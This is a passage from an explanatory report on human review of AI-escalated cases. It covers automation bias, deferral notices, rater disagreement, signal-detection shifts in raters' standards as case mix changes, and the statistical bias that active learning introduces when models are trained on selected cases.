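These groups of raters took part in separate studies, and the records do not show that raters were randomly assigned, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But Jain and colleagues saw the same pattern after dividing a single pool of raters into groups, which makes it more likely that people were following the AI.

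### Why the studies disagree

The two studies probably differ most in the cases they used. Jain and colleagues sampled sentences from what a chatbot had told real users. Most were easy for the AI, and the doubtful ones stood out. Shi and colleagues wanted tasks with room for improvement, so they looked for datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. This is a sensible way to study whether people can add anything, but it removes much of the routine work that makes an escalation rule attractive.

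The fact-checking AI also had a better measure of its confidence. Its developers had trained it for that one task, and they measured its confidence from up to 50 runs per sentence. The later study used general models and measured confidence from five sampled answers or from the model's own stated confidence. It also fitted its rules on training items and tested them on separate ones, including two datasets that weren't used in the fitting. Jain and colleagues set and scored their threshold on the same sentences, which tends to make the result look better than it would on new ones.

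The number of ratings per item also affects how accurate people appear. The fact-checking study averaged 5.5 ratings per sentence in its first round and three per item in the later one. On one of Shi and colleagues' datasets, some older data had been included in the unassisted group by mistake, giving it about seven ratings per question while the assisted groups had about three. The extra ratings made unassisted raters look better, and when the team removed those ratings, the apparent effect of assistance changed direction.

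Finally, the assistants worked differently. The only help that improved fact-checking was showing raters search results and quotations, which they could weigh for themselves. Both assistants in the later study worked without web search and showed raters proposed answers.

Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown. The fact-checking study is the closer match for a company that escalates cases from its own ordinary traffic, but it covers only one task and an AI built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. Lay raters might have an advantage over a stronger AI on fewer sentences. The later study is the better guide to whether a rule fitted on one set of tasks will work on another, and its evidence on that is discouraging.

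### Being told that the AI deferred

In practice, raters may know that a case reached them because an AI was unsure. In the wildlife experiment by Bondi and colleagues, a notice saying this made people slightly more accurate. The experiment also tested showing people the AI's prediction, with or without the notice.

The images were very hard. The deferral rule passed on only about 1% of images, and the ones it passed on were far from typical. On the more ordinary images used to set the rule, individual volunteers had been right 96.1% of the time. In the experiment, people who saw no message with an image were right 58.4% of the time, not far above the 50% they would get by guessing. (The volunteers and the participants were different people, and the researchers chose the 80 images so that the AI was right on exactly half, so the drop is only a rough indication.)

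Each participant saw 20 images under each of four conditions. The paper gives exact figures for two of the conditions, and the figures for the other two can be calculated from its averages.

| | AI's prediction hidden | AI's prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No notice of deferral | 58.4% | about 56.4% |
| Notice that the AI deferred | 61.9% | about 58.9% |

The notice raised accuracy by about three points on average, and the AI's prediction lowered it by about two. When participants saw a wrong prediction without the notice, their accuracy fell to 41.9%, worse than guessing. Correct predictions helped less than wrong ones hurt, because people already tended to agree with the AI on the images it got right. They also followed the AI more when they were unsure, as raters of escalated cases often are.

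Telling people that an AI is deferring to them can also do harm. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease commonly cause it. A patient may have any combination of these conditions, and each needs its own treatment. Every clinician handled three patients without AI and then six with it. For those six, one randomly chosen group saw the AI's scores for all three conditions. The other group saw the words "the model defers to you" in place of the scores the researchers had decided to withhold.

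The results below cover only the predictions marked for withholding, nearly all of which were wrong. The false negative rate is the share of needed treatments that clinicians did not give, and the false positive rate is the share of unneeded treatments that they gave.

| | Treatment accuracy | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI's predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
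| AI defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the bad predictions brought unneeded treatments back to about their original level. But when the AI deferred, clinicians still missed 42% of the treatments patients needed, compared with 31% without AI, a statistically significant increase. Overall accuracy was also lower, at 55% compared with 62% without AI, though this difference was not statistically significant.

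When the AI gave no score for a condition, clinicians may have taken that as a hint that the patient did not have it, even though they all had to confirm beforehand that it was not one. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the scores still on the screen drew attention to the other conditions. Unneeded treatments did not also fall, as they should have if clinicians had simply become more reluctant to treat, although the estimates are imprecise. Clinicians always assessed the patients without AI first, so tiredness or some other change during the survey could explain part of the rise.

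The size of the effect may depend on experience with AI decision tools. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools in their practice and by 2 points among those who had. The comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. They withheld every prediction they had classed as mostly wrong, plus a few correct ones, so that about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. No working system could do this, because it wouldn't have the true diagnoses. The method isolates how people react to a deferral. But a real rule would show people some confident mistakes and withhold many correct predictions, so accuracy could be quite different.

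A difference between the two experiments may explain their results. In the wildlife study, when the AI deferred, it deferred on the only question. In the clinician study, the AI answered some questions about a patient and left others unanswered, which made a missing answer easier to misread. Neither result justifies a general rule about telling raters that a case was escalated, but they do show that changing the wording on the screen can change the labels by several points for the same cases. The mix of cases can also affect accuracy. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) found that people were less accurate on whichever class made up most of the cases they received.

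### Mistakes and honest disagreement

In all these accuracy figures, an answer is wrong if it differs from the reference label. That is usually fair for a factual claim or a diagnosis, but when the question is which of two good answers is better, careful raters can disagree because they want different things.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often raters disagree about which answer is better in two collections of human preference labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers with four raters for each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Raters preferred different answers on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving out pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference.

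The researchers then read samples of these pairs to find out why. More than 75% of the disagreements involved things like the length or complexity of the answers, or a vague request. In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer ran to 356 words and the other to 53, and either could suit a reasonable person. Factual errors and similar faults in the answers played a part in 14% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. (A disagreement could have several causes.)

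The share of real disagreement is likely to be higher among escalated pairs than among these, which were not escalated, because AI judges tend to be less confident where people are divided.

A single label hides such a split. Suppose that 60% of people would prefer answer A and 40% answer B. If the reference label is A, a rater chosen at random will match it 60% of the time, and no amount of care or training will raise that figure without changing what the rater likes. The reference label may also come from a small panel. Three randomly chosen people will produce a majority for A with probability

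0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

and for B the other 35.2% of the time. A fourth person will then match the panel's label with probability 0.6 × 0.648 + 0.4 × 0.352, or about 53%. By this measure, a perfectly conscientious rater looks barely better than a coin toss.

In the running example, people got 375 of the 1,500 escalated cases wrong, or 25%. Suppose 500 of the 1,500 were matters of taste on which people split 60 to 40, with the majority view as the reference label. Raters would differ from the label on about 200 of them. The other 175 errors would come from the 1,000 cases that have a right answer, an error rate of 17.5% on those cases. A manager who saw only the 25% figure might retrain or dismiss raters for having minority tastes.

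One of the datasets in the study by Shi and colleagues comes close to this situation. Raters chose which of two chatbot replies they thought the original user had preferred, without seeing the earlier conversation. The majority vote matched the user's choice 46.1% of the time. In one pair, the user had asked whether music can have bad effects on hormones, and one reply ended by asking about a film the user had seen. The user preferred that reply, as did all three unassisted raters. Both AI models chose the other reply, and one assistant told raters that the film question seemed out of place. All three raters who saw that advice agreed with the AI. It is hard to call either choice a mistake, since the raters couldn't see the earlier conversation.

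Developers can partly separate the two kinds of disagreement if they collect several labels for each case and keep every vote. Many datasets keep only the majority's choice, so a three-to-two split and a unanimous vote enter the training data as the same label. Developers can also give raters more information and check whether their labels change. Quotations from the web moved fact-checkers towards the reference label, as one would expect if the fact-checkers had been missing facts. Such quotations would not settle whether a short answer about necklaces is better than a long one.

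## How the mix of cases shifts raters' standards

The example in the first table kept the rater's sensitivity at 80% and specificity at 90% when the rater moved from ordinary sentences to escalated ones. For real raters, both often change. Someone who has just cleared fifty sentences in a row tends to let a doubtful one through, while someone who has found an error in every second sentence tends to flag it. The two raters may be equally good at spotting errors and still label the same sentence differently.

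### The decision criterion

Signal detection theory, a model that psychologists use for yes-or-no judgements, separates a rater's skill from the rater's standard. It represents the rater's evidence that a sentence contains a factual error as a single number. Sentences with errors usually produce higher numbers than correct sentences, but the two groups overlap. In the simplest version, the numbers for correct sentences follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the numbers for wrong sentences follow an identical curve centred on d′ (read "d prime"). A larger d′ means the rater can tell the two groups apart more easily. The rater flags a sentence when its number is above a threshold called the decision criterion.

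The best threshold depends on prevalence. Suppose that missing an error costs as much as a false alarm, which means flagging a correct sentence. The rater should then flag a sentence whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right. If p is the prevalence, that happens when p times the height of the second curve is greater than 1 − p times the height of the first. At evidence x, the second curve is exp(d′x − d′²/2) times as high as the first, which gives

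best threshold = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

If half of the sentences contain errors, the logarithm is 0 and the best threshold for a rater with a d′ of 2 is 1. At that threshold, the rater catches about 84% of the errors and flags about 16% of the correct sentences. If only 5% of the sentences contain errors, the best threshold rises to about 2.47, and the rater catches about 32% of the errors and flags about 0.7% of the correct sentences. The rater is equally skilled in both queues, but because the threshold is higher in the second, a sentence with evidence of 2 gets a "yes" in the first queue and a "no" in the second.

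Catching 32% of errors sounds like poor work, but it produces the fewest mistakes. Among 1,000 sentences at 5% prevalence, the strict rater misses 34 errors and raises 6 false alarms. With the threshold at 1, the same rater would miss only 8 errors but raise about 151 false alarms. The strict standard is a problem only if misses cost more than false alarms, or if someone later treats the labels as though the rater had used a fixed standard. (If a miss costs 19 times as much as a false alarm, the best threshold at 5% prevalence is 1 again.)

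Researchers estimate both quantities from a rater's answers:

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −[z(sensitivity) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

Here z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, and c is how far the threshold is from the midpoint between the two curves. A positive c means a strict rater. In the example, c is 0 at 50% prevalence and 1.47 at 5%.

People do shift in this direction. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in a bag or a tumour in a scan. Each comparison was between a condition with targets in 40% to 60% of cases and one with targets in 1% to 30%. When targets were rare, c was 1.80 standard deviations higher on average, a very large shift, and d′ did not change reliably. The average may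 be somewhat too high, because smaller studies reported larger shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. The missing data are unlikely to reverse the direction.

### Radiologists with more cancers to read

An escalation rule that keeps suspicious cases raises prevalence, so it should push raters the other way, towards a looser standard. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) studied radiologists reading a high-prevalence list. Half of its 758 mammograms, all from a Swedish screening programme, came from women diagnosed with cancer within two years, compared with about 1% in ordinary screening. The radiologists read the whole list without AI, then again at least six weeks later with an AI system's scores on the screen. Nobody told them how many cancers to expect. The researchers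 compared their decisions with those made on the same mammograms during the original screening.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Half-cancer list, no AI | 81% | 67% |
| Half-cancer list, with AI | 75% | 86% |

When the radiologists read the list in which half the cases were cancer without AI, they found 75 more cancers than the original readers had, and recalled 124 healthy women instead of 6. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was on the list and loosened their standard without meaning to.

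That is probably part of the explanation, but the figures don't fit a change of standard alone. Using the formulas above, c fell from about 0.9 to −0.2, but d′ also fell, from about 2.4 to 1.3. If only the threshold had moved, raising sensitivity to 81% would have left specificity near 94%. Most of the extra false alarms therefore need another cause, and the study offers several. The original readers were different radiologists. They could also see each woman's biopsy history and reported symptoms, while the study's readers had no history and no earlier mammograms for comparison. (The calculation is rough, since these were joint decisions by pairs of radiologists and real evidence need not follow two identical bell curves.)

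Researchers in an earlier study had set the AI's threshold to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening. In the second reading, the AI's scores moved the readers part of the way back towards that standard. With AI, they missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had missed without it. An AI judge's verdict on an escalated case could therefore shift a rater's standard as well as their answer on that case.

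Most triage would also produce lists with far fewer cancers than one in every two cases. In the model, the best threshold moves by the change in ln((1 − p)/p) divided by d′, where p is prevalence. If d′ is 2, the Norwegian rule described earlier, which would have raised prevalence from 0.69% to 1.52%, lowers the best threshold by about 0.4. Raising prevalence to 50% lowers it by about 2.5.

Simulations of triage usually leave out the shift in raters' standards. In *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification*, Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues (2019) used about 2,650 mammograms that 101 radiologists had already read for other studies. They simulated an AI system removing the low-risk mammograms, gave each removed one the lowest possible suspicion score, and kept the radiologists' original scores for the rest. Removing mammograms with AI scores of 5 or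 below cut the reading by 47% and removed 7% of the cancers. Average performance changed by less than 1%.

Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues state the assumption and suggest that, in practice, higher prevalence might make radiologists more sensitive. Two features of the simulation would have hidden such a shift. About a quarter of the original mammograms showed cancer, so the radiologists had already formed their standards on an unusual mix of cases. The simulation also measured performance by the area under a curve that covers every possible threshold, so a radiologist who only became stricter or looser would score about the same.

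The best evidence from practice is the MASAI trial in Sweden, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. If radiologists had only loosened their standard, specificity would have fallen as sensitivity rose. Radiologists and AI together were evidently better at telling cancers from healthy tissue than two radiologists were.

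However, MASAI was not designed to isolate the effect of prevalence. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report that a radiologist still read every mammogram. The AI sent those with the highest of its ten risk scores to two readers and the rest to one, in separate worklists. Readers saw the risk score and, for the three highest scores, marks on suspicious areas. They were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false positive. Any of these features could have raised sensitivity.

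The overall specificity could also hide two opposite shifts, with radiologists becoming looser on the high-risk worklist and stricter on the other. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to choose the group. Any standard they carried from one session to the next would have made the groups look more alike. The trial's results are encouraging for AI-supported screening, but a company cannot learn from them what would happen to raters who never saw the low-risk cases.

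### Missed cells in a labelling operation

Companies that label data can change raters' standards without changing the cases they need labelled. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants judged whether each white blood cell they saw was a blast, an abnormal cell that is often a sign of leukaemia.

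The researchers wanted labels for two thirds of the images, and 20% of those were blasts for every participant. The other third had known answers, which the app used to give feedback after each image and to rank the participants. For half of the participants, 20% of these feedback images were blasts, and for the other half 50% were. Within each half, some participants answered yes or no, and others used a slider to give the probability that the cell was a blast.

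When blasts made up 20% of the feedback images, individual participants missed around 35% to 40% of the blasts among the other images and raised false alarms on around 10% to 15% of the normal cells. When blasts made up 50% of the feedback images, participants missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, which made the two error rates much more even, although the cells to be labelled were the same. The 50% feedback also raised the share of blasts among all the images participants saw from 20% to 30%, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of being corrected from the effect of seeing more blasts.

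The participants at 20% prevalence were less strict than the formula's optimum. Their error rates give a c of about 0.4, but a c of about 0.9 would minimize mistakes at that prevalence and skill level. The worked example shows the direction of the shift, but real raters may move only part of the way to the optimum.

Having several people label each image and vote may not remove such errors, because voting cancels mistakes that differ from person to person but not those caused by a standard everyone shares. Epping and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which students labelled the same kind of image, knowing what share were blasts. When 10% were blasts, individuals missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven missed even more. Voting helped when the share was less extreme.

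The arithmetic turns at one half. If each of three people has probability q of recognising a blast, and they judge independently, the majority recognises it with probability

q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

which is lower than q whenever q is below 0.5. The strict rater in the worked example has a q of 0.32 and misses 68% of errors. A majority vote of three such raters would miss about 76%, and a vote of seven about 85%. More raters would make the labels more consistent and, for the rare cases, more consistently wrong.

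In the field experiment, a vote of nine people with 20% feedback still missed 28% of the blasts. Asking for probabilities and averaging them led to considerably fewer misses, because a hesitant "no" then counts for less than a confident one. The largest improvement came from correcting the averages afterwards with a formula:

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

Here p is the probability that the raters gave, f is the corrected probability, and the researchers chose α and β to fit the images with known answers. In one set of labels, about 75% of the cells that the group gave a probability between 0.29 and 0.43 were blasts. With α at 1 and β at 1.7, for example, the formula turns 0.36 into about 0.75, which changes the cell's label from non-blast to blast.

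The researchers first corrected each person's probabilities, then the group's average. Correcting only the individual probabilities made the results worse, with a miss rate of 58%, perhaps because each person had judged too few images with known answers. After the second correction, groups of nine missed about 9% of the blasts and had a false alarm rate of about 3%.

Image classifiers trained on the labels had similar problems. Those trained on the yes-or-no votes with 20% feedback missed 24% of the blasts in new images, slightly less than the 28% missing from the labels. Classifiers trained on the fully corrected labels missed the fewest.

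Epping and colleagues advise companies to keep two sets of items with known answers: one that matches the real mix of cases, for measuring raters, and one that can contain more of the rare class, for giving them feedback. They tested only one task and two mixes, so the best mix for other tasks is unknown. The correction also needs reliable reference labels, which escalated cases often lack.

### When a rare category widens

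In 2018, Levari and colleagues reported a shift in the opposite direction. They showed people dots one at a time, ranging in colour from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became rarer, people called more of the in-between dots blue. Similarly, when threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rarer, people began to judge milder examples as threatening or unethical.

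*'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness* (Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues, 2024) found a small effect of the same kind. The researchers gave 138 students 240 short descriptions of a person's behaviour and asked whether the behaviour in each was part of a mental illness. For about half the students, the share of clear cases fell from a third to about 4%, and these students became more likely to count ambiguous behaviour, such as having few social contacts, as illness. The result only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers estimated that their study had about a 65% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

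Feedback explains much of the difference between these results and the visual search studies. In 100 cases at 50% prevalence, the rater with a d′ of 2 and a threshold of 1 makes about 8 misses and 8 false alarms. If prevalence falls to 20% and the threshold stays the same, the rater makes about 3 misses and 13 false alarms. If told about each mistake, the rater will notice that most are false alarms and start to say "yes" less often. Without feedback, the rater notices only that "yes" has become a less common answer, and may wonder whether the standard has become too strict.

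Caruso and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Lyu and others that tested the effect of feedback directly, using judgements such as the colour of a dot. When blue dots became rare, people who got no feedback widened the category of blue, while people who got feedback after every dot narrowed it. In the meta-analysis, feedback after every case was associated with a considerably larger shift towards strictness. Feedback summaries at the end of a block of cases had no reliable effect, but all the evidence on them came from one publication.

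In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) then tried the same design on blood cells, with 25 novices and 21 professionals, most of them medical technologists. Each person saw 120 images, half of them blasts, and then 240 images, 20% of them blasts. They did this once with feedback after every image and once without. With feedback, both groups became stricter when blasts became rare. Without it, neither group's standard changed significantly. The professionals' standard changed less than the novices' and was already fairly strict at the start, perhaps because they were used to seeing few blasts at work.

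In one study, experts and non-experts shifted their standards in opposite directions when fractures were rarer. In *Hip fracture or not*, Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2023) gave experts (radiologists, orthopaedists and emergency physicians) and non-experts (other doctors and medical students) sets of 50 X-rays, without feedback. Either 80% or 20% of the X-rays in a set showed a broken hip. From the 80% set to the 20% set, experts became slightly stricter about calling a fracture, and their miss rate rose from 20% to 24%. Non-experts became slightly looser, and their miss rate fell from 28% to 25%. The researchers suggest that experts draw on years of experience with real fracture rates, which the others lack.

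This is weak evidence for a reversal. The difference between the groups was barely significant (p = 0.04), and neither group's own shift was significant. The two sets also shared only 15 X-rays, so part of the difference may come from the images. Across visual search studies, Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how far their standards move.

Lyu and colleagues point out that whether a bag contains a gun, or a group of Ls contains a T, has a definite right answer, while "blue" and "unethical" leave room for people to redraw the boundary. People widen a category most reliably when it leaves this room, they get no feedback, and they don't know how common the category is. Many of the labels that AI developers ask for, such as "harmful", "misleading" or "disrespectful", seem to have similarly flexible boundaries.

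### How long a standard lasts

A shift in raters' standards can persist after the mix of cases that caused it has changed. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, analysed more than 300,000 judgements of skin lesions on DiagnosUs by 803 people, whose medical training ranged from none to a medical degree. Each block had 80 images, of which 20% or 50% showed skin cancer, and raters either received feedback during the block or did not. People could do up to four blocks a day for six days, which produced 2,080 usable pairs of consecutive blocks.

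People were stricter in the block after a 20% block with feedback and looser in the block after a 50% block with feedback. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next one. The carry-over was as strong in the second half of the next block as in the first, and Wolfe found no sign that it faded when people waited hours or days before continuing. It presumably fades eventually, but Wolfe compares it to something learned, such as the name of a capital city, rather than to eyes adjusting to the dark.

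The blood cell study had a similar result. Some novices received feedback in the first half of the experiment, and by the end of that half blasts made up 20% of the images. These novices stayed strict when the share returned to 50% and the feedback stopped, and they showed no sign of adjusting over the next 120 images.

The mix of cases in the training set therefore matters to a labelling company. Raters often practise on cases with known answers and then move to real work with little or no feedback. If half of the practice cases are violations but only 5% of the real ones are, raters may keep applying the practice standard for some time. The same could happen when a company introduces an escalation rule, because experienced raters may keep the standard they learned on the old mix while new raters learn theirs on the new one. A manager would then see the two groups disagree on the same posts,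 even though neither is careless.

### Which way escalation pushes raters

Suppose raters decide whether posts are harmful. Harmful posts become more common in their queue if the AI mainly approves acceptable posts, and rarer if it mainly deletes obvious violations. The experiments suggest that raters' standards shift as follows.

| Share of harmful posts in the queue | Raters get prompt feedback or know the mix | Raters get no feedback and the category is vague |
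|---|---|---|
| Rises | They flag more readily | They flag less readily |
| Falls | They flag less readily | They flag more readily |

Dozens of experiments support the entry "they flag less readily" for raters who have feedback when harmful posts become rarer, so its evidence is by far the strongest. The mammography study supports the entry above it, with the confounds already mentioned. The right-hand column rests mainly on Levari and colleagues and the work that followed. The blood cell and skin lesion studies found no significant shift without feedback. None of these experiments followed raters through months of work on cases that an AI had escalated.

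If a company deletes obvious violations automatically and gives its raters no feedback, the raters could slowly start labeling rude or tasteless posts "harmful". If the company trains the AI on those labels, the AI may begin to delete such posts by itself. Feedback would help only if the reference labels stay fixed, and they may drift too if they come from a panel of raters who work on the same queue. Telling raters that the AI deferred a case could also affect their standard if they take it as a hint about what they are likely to find.

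Comparisons between two answers are probably less affected by the mix of cases. If the answers appear in random order, the better one comes first about half the time, whichever cases the rule escalates. The problem returns when raters can also declare a tie, mark both answers as unacceptable, or say how much better one is, because each of these judgments requires a standard.

Escalated cases are usually harder as well, and difficulty is separate from prevalence. In the formula for the best threshold, d′ divides the term that contains prevalence, so the mix of cases shifts the threshold more when the evidence is weak (low d′). The table below gives the sensitivity and false alarm rate of a rater who uses the best threshold.

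| | 20% prevalence | 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Easier cases (d′ = 2) | 62% and 5% | 84% and 16% |
| Harder cases (d′ = 1) | 19% and 3% | 69% and 31% |

Lowering prevalence from 50% to 20% reduces sensitivity by 22 points on the easier cases and by 50 points on the harder ones. A rater who can barely tell positive cases from negative ones does best by relying on which kind is more common. If real raters behave anything like this, their labels on escalated cases will depend heavily on what they expect to find.

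Harder cases can also make a rater's standard appear to change when it hasn't. In the hip-fracture study, practitioners appeared stricter on the fractures that were hard to see, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a statistical artifact. Only the fractures had difficulty ratings, so the researchers had to use the same healthy X-rays, and therefore the same false alarm rate, for every difficulty level. For example, a rater might always require the same amount of evidence and raise false alarms on 16% of healthy cases. If that rater detects 84% of easy fractures and 50% of hard ones, c rises from 0 to 0.5.

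The experiments on blood cells and skin lesions isolated the effect of prevalence by varying it while drawing images from the same collections. Zhang and colleagues compared levels of difficulty only in the set where 80% of the X-rays showed a fracture. An escalation rule changes prevalence and difficulty at the same time, so if raters' flag rate moves after a company introduces one, the company cannot tell from that rate alone whether the cases or the raters' standard changed. It would need to give raters some of the same cases before and after introducing the rule.

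## What active learning shows about training on selected cases

Labels on escalated cases often become training data, whatever standard the raters applied. Researchers have long studied the effects of training on selected cases in active learning, where the model selects which cases people label.

Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* describes the usual procedure. The developer starts with a large pool of unlabelled cases, has people label a few at random, and trains a model on them. People then label the case the model is least certain about, and the developer retrains the model, repeating these two steps until the labelling budget runs out.

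The savings can be enormous when the problem is simple. Suppose a million posts are lined up from mildest to most severe, and every post beyond some unknown point breaks the rules. A person labels the middle post. If it breaks the rules, the point lies in the milder half, and otherwise in the more severe half. Each label halves the remaining range, so about 20 labels find the point, while random labelling would need about a million for the same precision. (This assumes that every label is right and that a single dividing point exists.)

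An escalation rule based on confidence sends people much the same cases as active learning does, but for a different reason. A company escalates a case to get a correct decision on it. If the model has low confidence on a thousand nearly identical posts, the company has to escalate them all, even though the last 900 labels may barely improve the model. In active learning, the developer only wants a better model and can leave the other cases undecided.

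The developer also controls the probability that each case gets a label, and can keep it above zero for every case. A company with an escalation rule could do the same, but people would spend time on cases the AI had probably got right. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues rule out active learning for this reason in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*. Fraud investigators can check only a few transactions a day, and would ignore requests to check one that was informative but probably genuine.

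### How a model can miss a whole group

*Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) gives a small example in which choosing the most uncertain cases fails no matter how many labels people provide. The version below uses the paper's proportions with 10,000 invented posts. Each post has a score. The model can learn only a cut-off score, and it flags every post at or above it as a violation.

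| Group, from lowest score to highest | Posts | Correct label | Errors with the learned cut-off | Errors with the best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,500 | All acceptable | 0 | 0 |
| B | 500 | All violations | 500 | 0 |
| C | 500 | Lower half acceptable, upper half violations | 0 | 250 |
| D | 4,500 | All violations | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 500 (5%) | 250 (2.5%) |

If people first label ten random posts, there is a 60% chance (0.95^10) that none comes from group B. Suppose all ten come from the large groups, A and D. The first cut-off then falls about halfway between them, in group C. People next label the posts nearest the cut-off, which are also in group C, and the cut-off settles at the boundary between acceptable posts and violations. Every later query is also in group C.

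The model confidently clears all 500 posts in group B, so no person sees them. Its error rate stays at 5% even with unlimited labels, although a cut-off just below group B would halve it. In the selection formula given earlier, e(x) is zero for group B. A hundred random labels would have had a 99.4% chance of including at least one post from group B.

One way to avoid the problem, described by Dasgupta, is to keep every cut-off that the labels so far haven't ruled out. Labels from groups A and D alone don't rule out any of the cut-offs between those groups. Some of these cut-offs flag group B and others clear it, so a person labels a post from that group. Most models have far too many plausible versions to list, although some algorithms can track them indirectly.

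Dasgupta and Hsu propose sorting the pool into clusters before anyone labels it. People then label random cases from each cluster, and the method stops sampling a cluster once its labels mostly agree. If group B forms its own cluster, people label some of its cases before the method can stop sampling it.

This method can also waste labels. Dasgupta and Hsu consider two clusters of equal size. In one, 5% of cases have the minority label, and the other is evenly split. Their rule takes ten times as many labels from the evenly split cluster, even if nothing could separate its two halves and a little more work would have sorted out the other cluster. The method could waste labels in the same way on pairs of chatbot answers where people's tastes are evenly divided.

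### A biased start with a language model

A language model has learned a lot about text before it is trained on any labels, which might keep it from missing a group. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) tested this with DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, on classes that made up about 1% of the documents. Random sampling finds too few examples of a class this rare, so developers usually get their first examples from a keyword search or something similar, which finds some kinds of example and misses others.

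To imitate this, Silcock and Löwe started with 100 labelled documents, including 50 from a single part of the rare class. In one task, the model had to find hate speech against religious groups, and the 50 examples all targeted Muslims. In the other, it had to find news about world affairs or sport, and the 50 examples were all about world affairs. Each method then chose 1,000 more documents over ten rounds, with retraining after each round. The table shows the share of test documents that the final model found, averaged over 25 runs.

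| How the method chose documents | Sport (missing at the start) | Hate speech against other religions (missing at the start) | Hate speech against Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56% | 17% | 49% |
| Least certain | 90% | 2% | 10% |
| Least like the labelled documents | 91% | 55% | 53% |

On news, the biased start hardly mattered. Sports articles seem to be easy to recognise once a few have labels, and choosing the least certain documents worked very well. On hate speech, the same method found almost no hateful comments directed at the missing groups and did far worse than random choice. The method in the last row, discriminative active learning, doesn't use the first model's confidence. It trains a second classifier to tell labelled documents from unlabelled ones and picks those the classifier rates most likely to be unlabelled. Of the 101 hateful comments it found for labelling,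 94 were directed at the missing groups.

The biased start only partly explains the 2%. Choosing the least certain comments also worked badly when the first examples covered every religion, and the model then found only 5% of the hate speech. The test set contained 63 comments about the missing groups, and every method raised many false alarms on this task. Still, choosing the least certain comments is the method closest to an ordinary escalation threshold, and here it did worse than choosing at random on the cases the developer didn't know were missing.

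An overall score would not have revealed the gap. On F1, a common measure that combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, the best of the nine methods scored 0.18, discriminative active learning 0.16 and random choice 0.13. Neither of the last two was significantly worse than the best. Silcock and Löwe could measure the missing groups separately only because the dataset recorded which religion each comment targeted.

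### Weighting the selected labels

If a developer knows how likely each case was to get a label, weights can undo the effect of selection on the average loss. (The loss is the penalty for each case, such as the −ln penalty for a reward model.) Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, derived weights for the usual situation, in which cases leave a fixed pool one at a time and the model changes along the way. They call the result the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE:

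estimated loss = (1/M) Σ v_m L_m

v_m = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1]

The pool has N cases and people label M of them. L_m is the loss on the mth case they label, and v_m is its weight. Just before picking this case, the selection method gave it probability q_m of being picked.

Before the mth pick, N − m + 1 cases remain, so random selection would give each a chance of 1/(N − m + 1). The term 1/((N − m + 1) q_m) divides that chance by the actual one. If selection was random, the term and the weight both equal 1. The term is below 1 for a case that was more likely to be picked than under random selection, and above 1 for a case that was less likely. The factor (N − M)/(N − m) makes the correction slightly smaller for early picks, so that the weight averages 1 at every position in the order. If people label the whole pool, every weight is 1, because the factor is zero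 for every pick before the last, and the last pick has only one case to choose from.

Suppose people will label 100 cases from a pool of 1,000. The first case picked has a weight of about 0.28 if it was five times as likely to be picked as under random selection, and about 4.6 if it was a fifth as likely.

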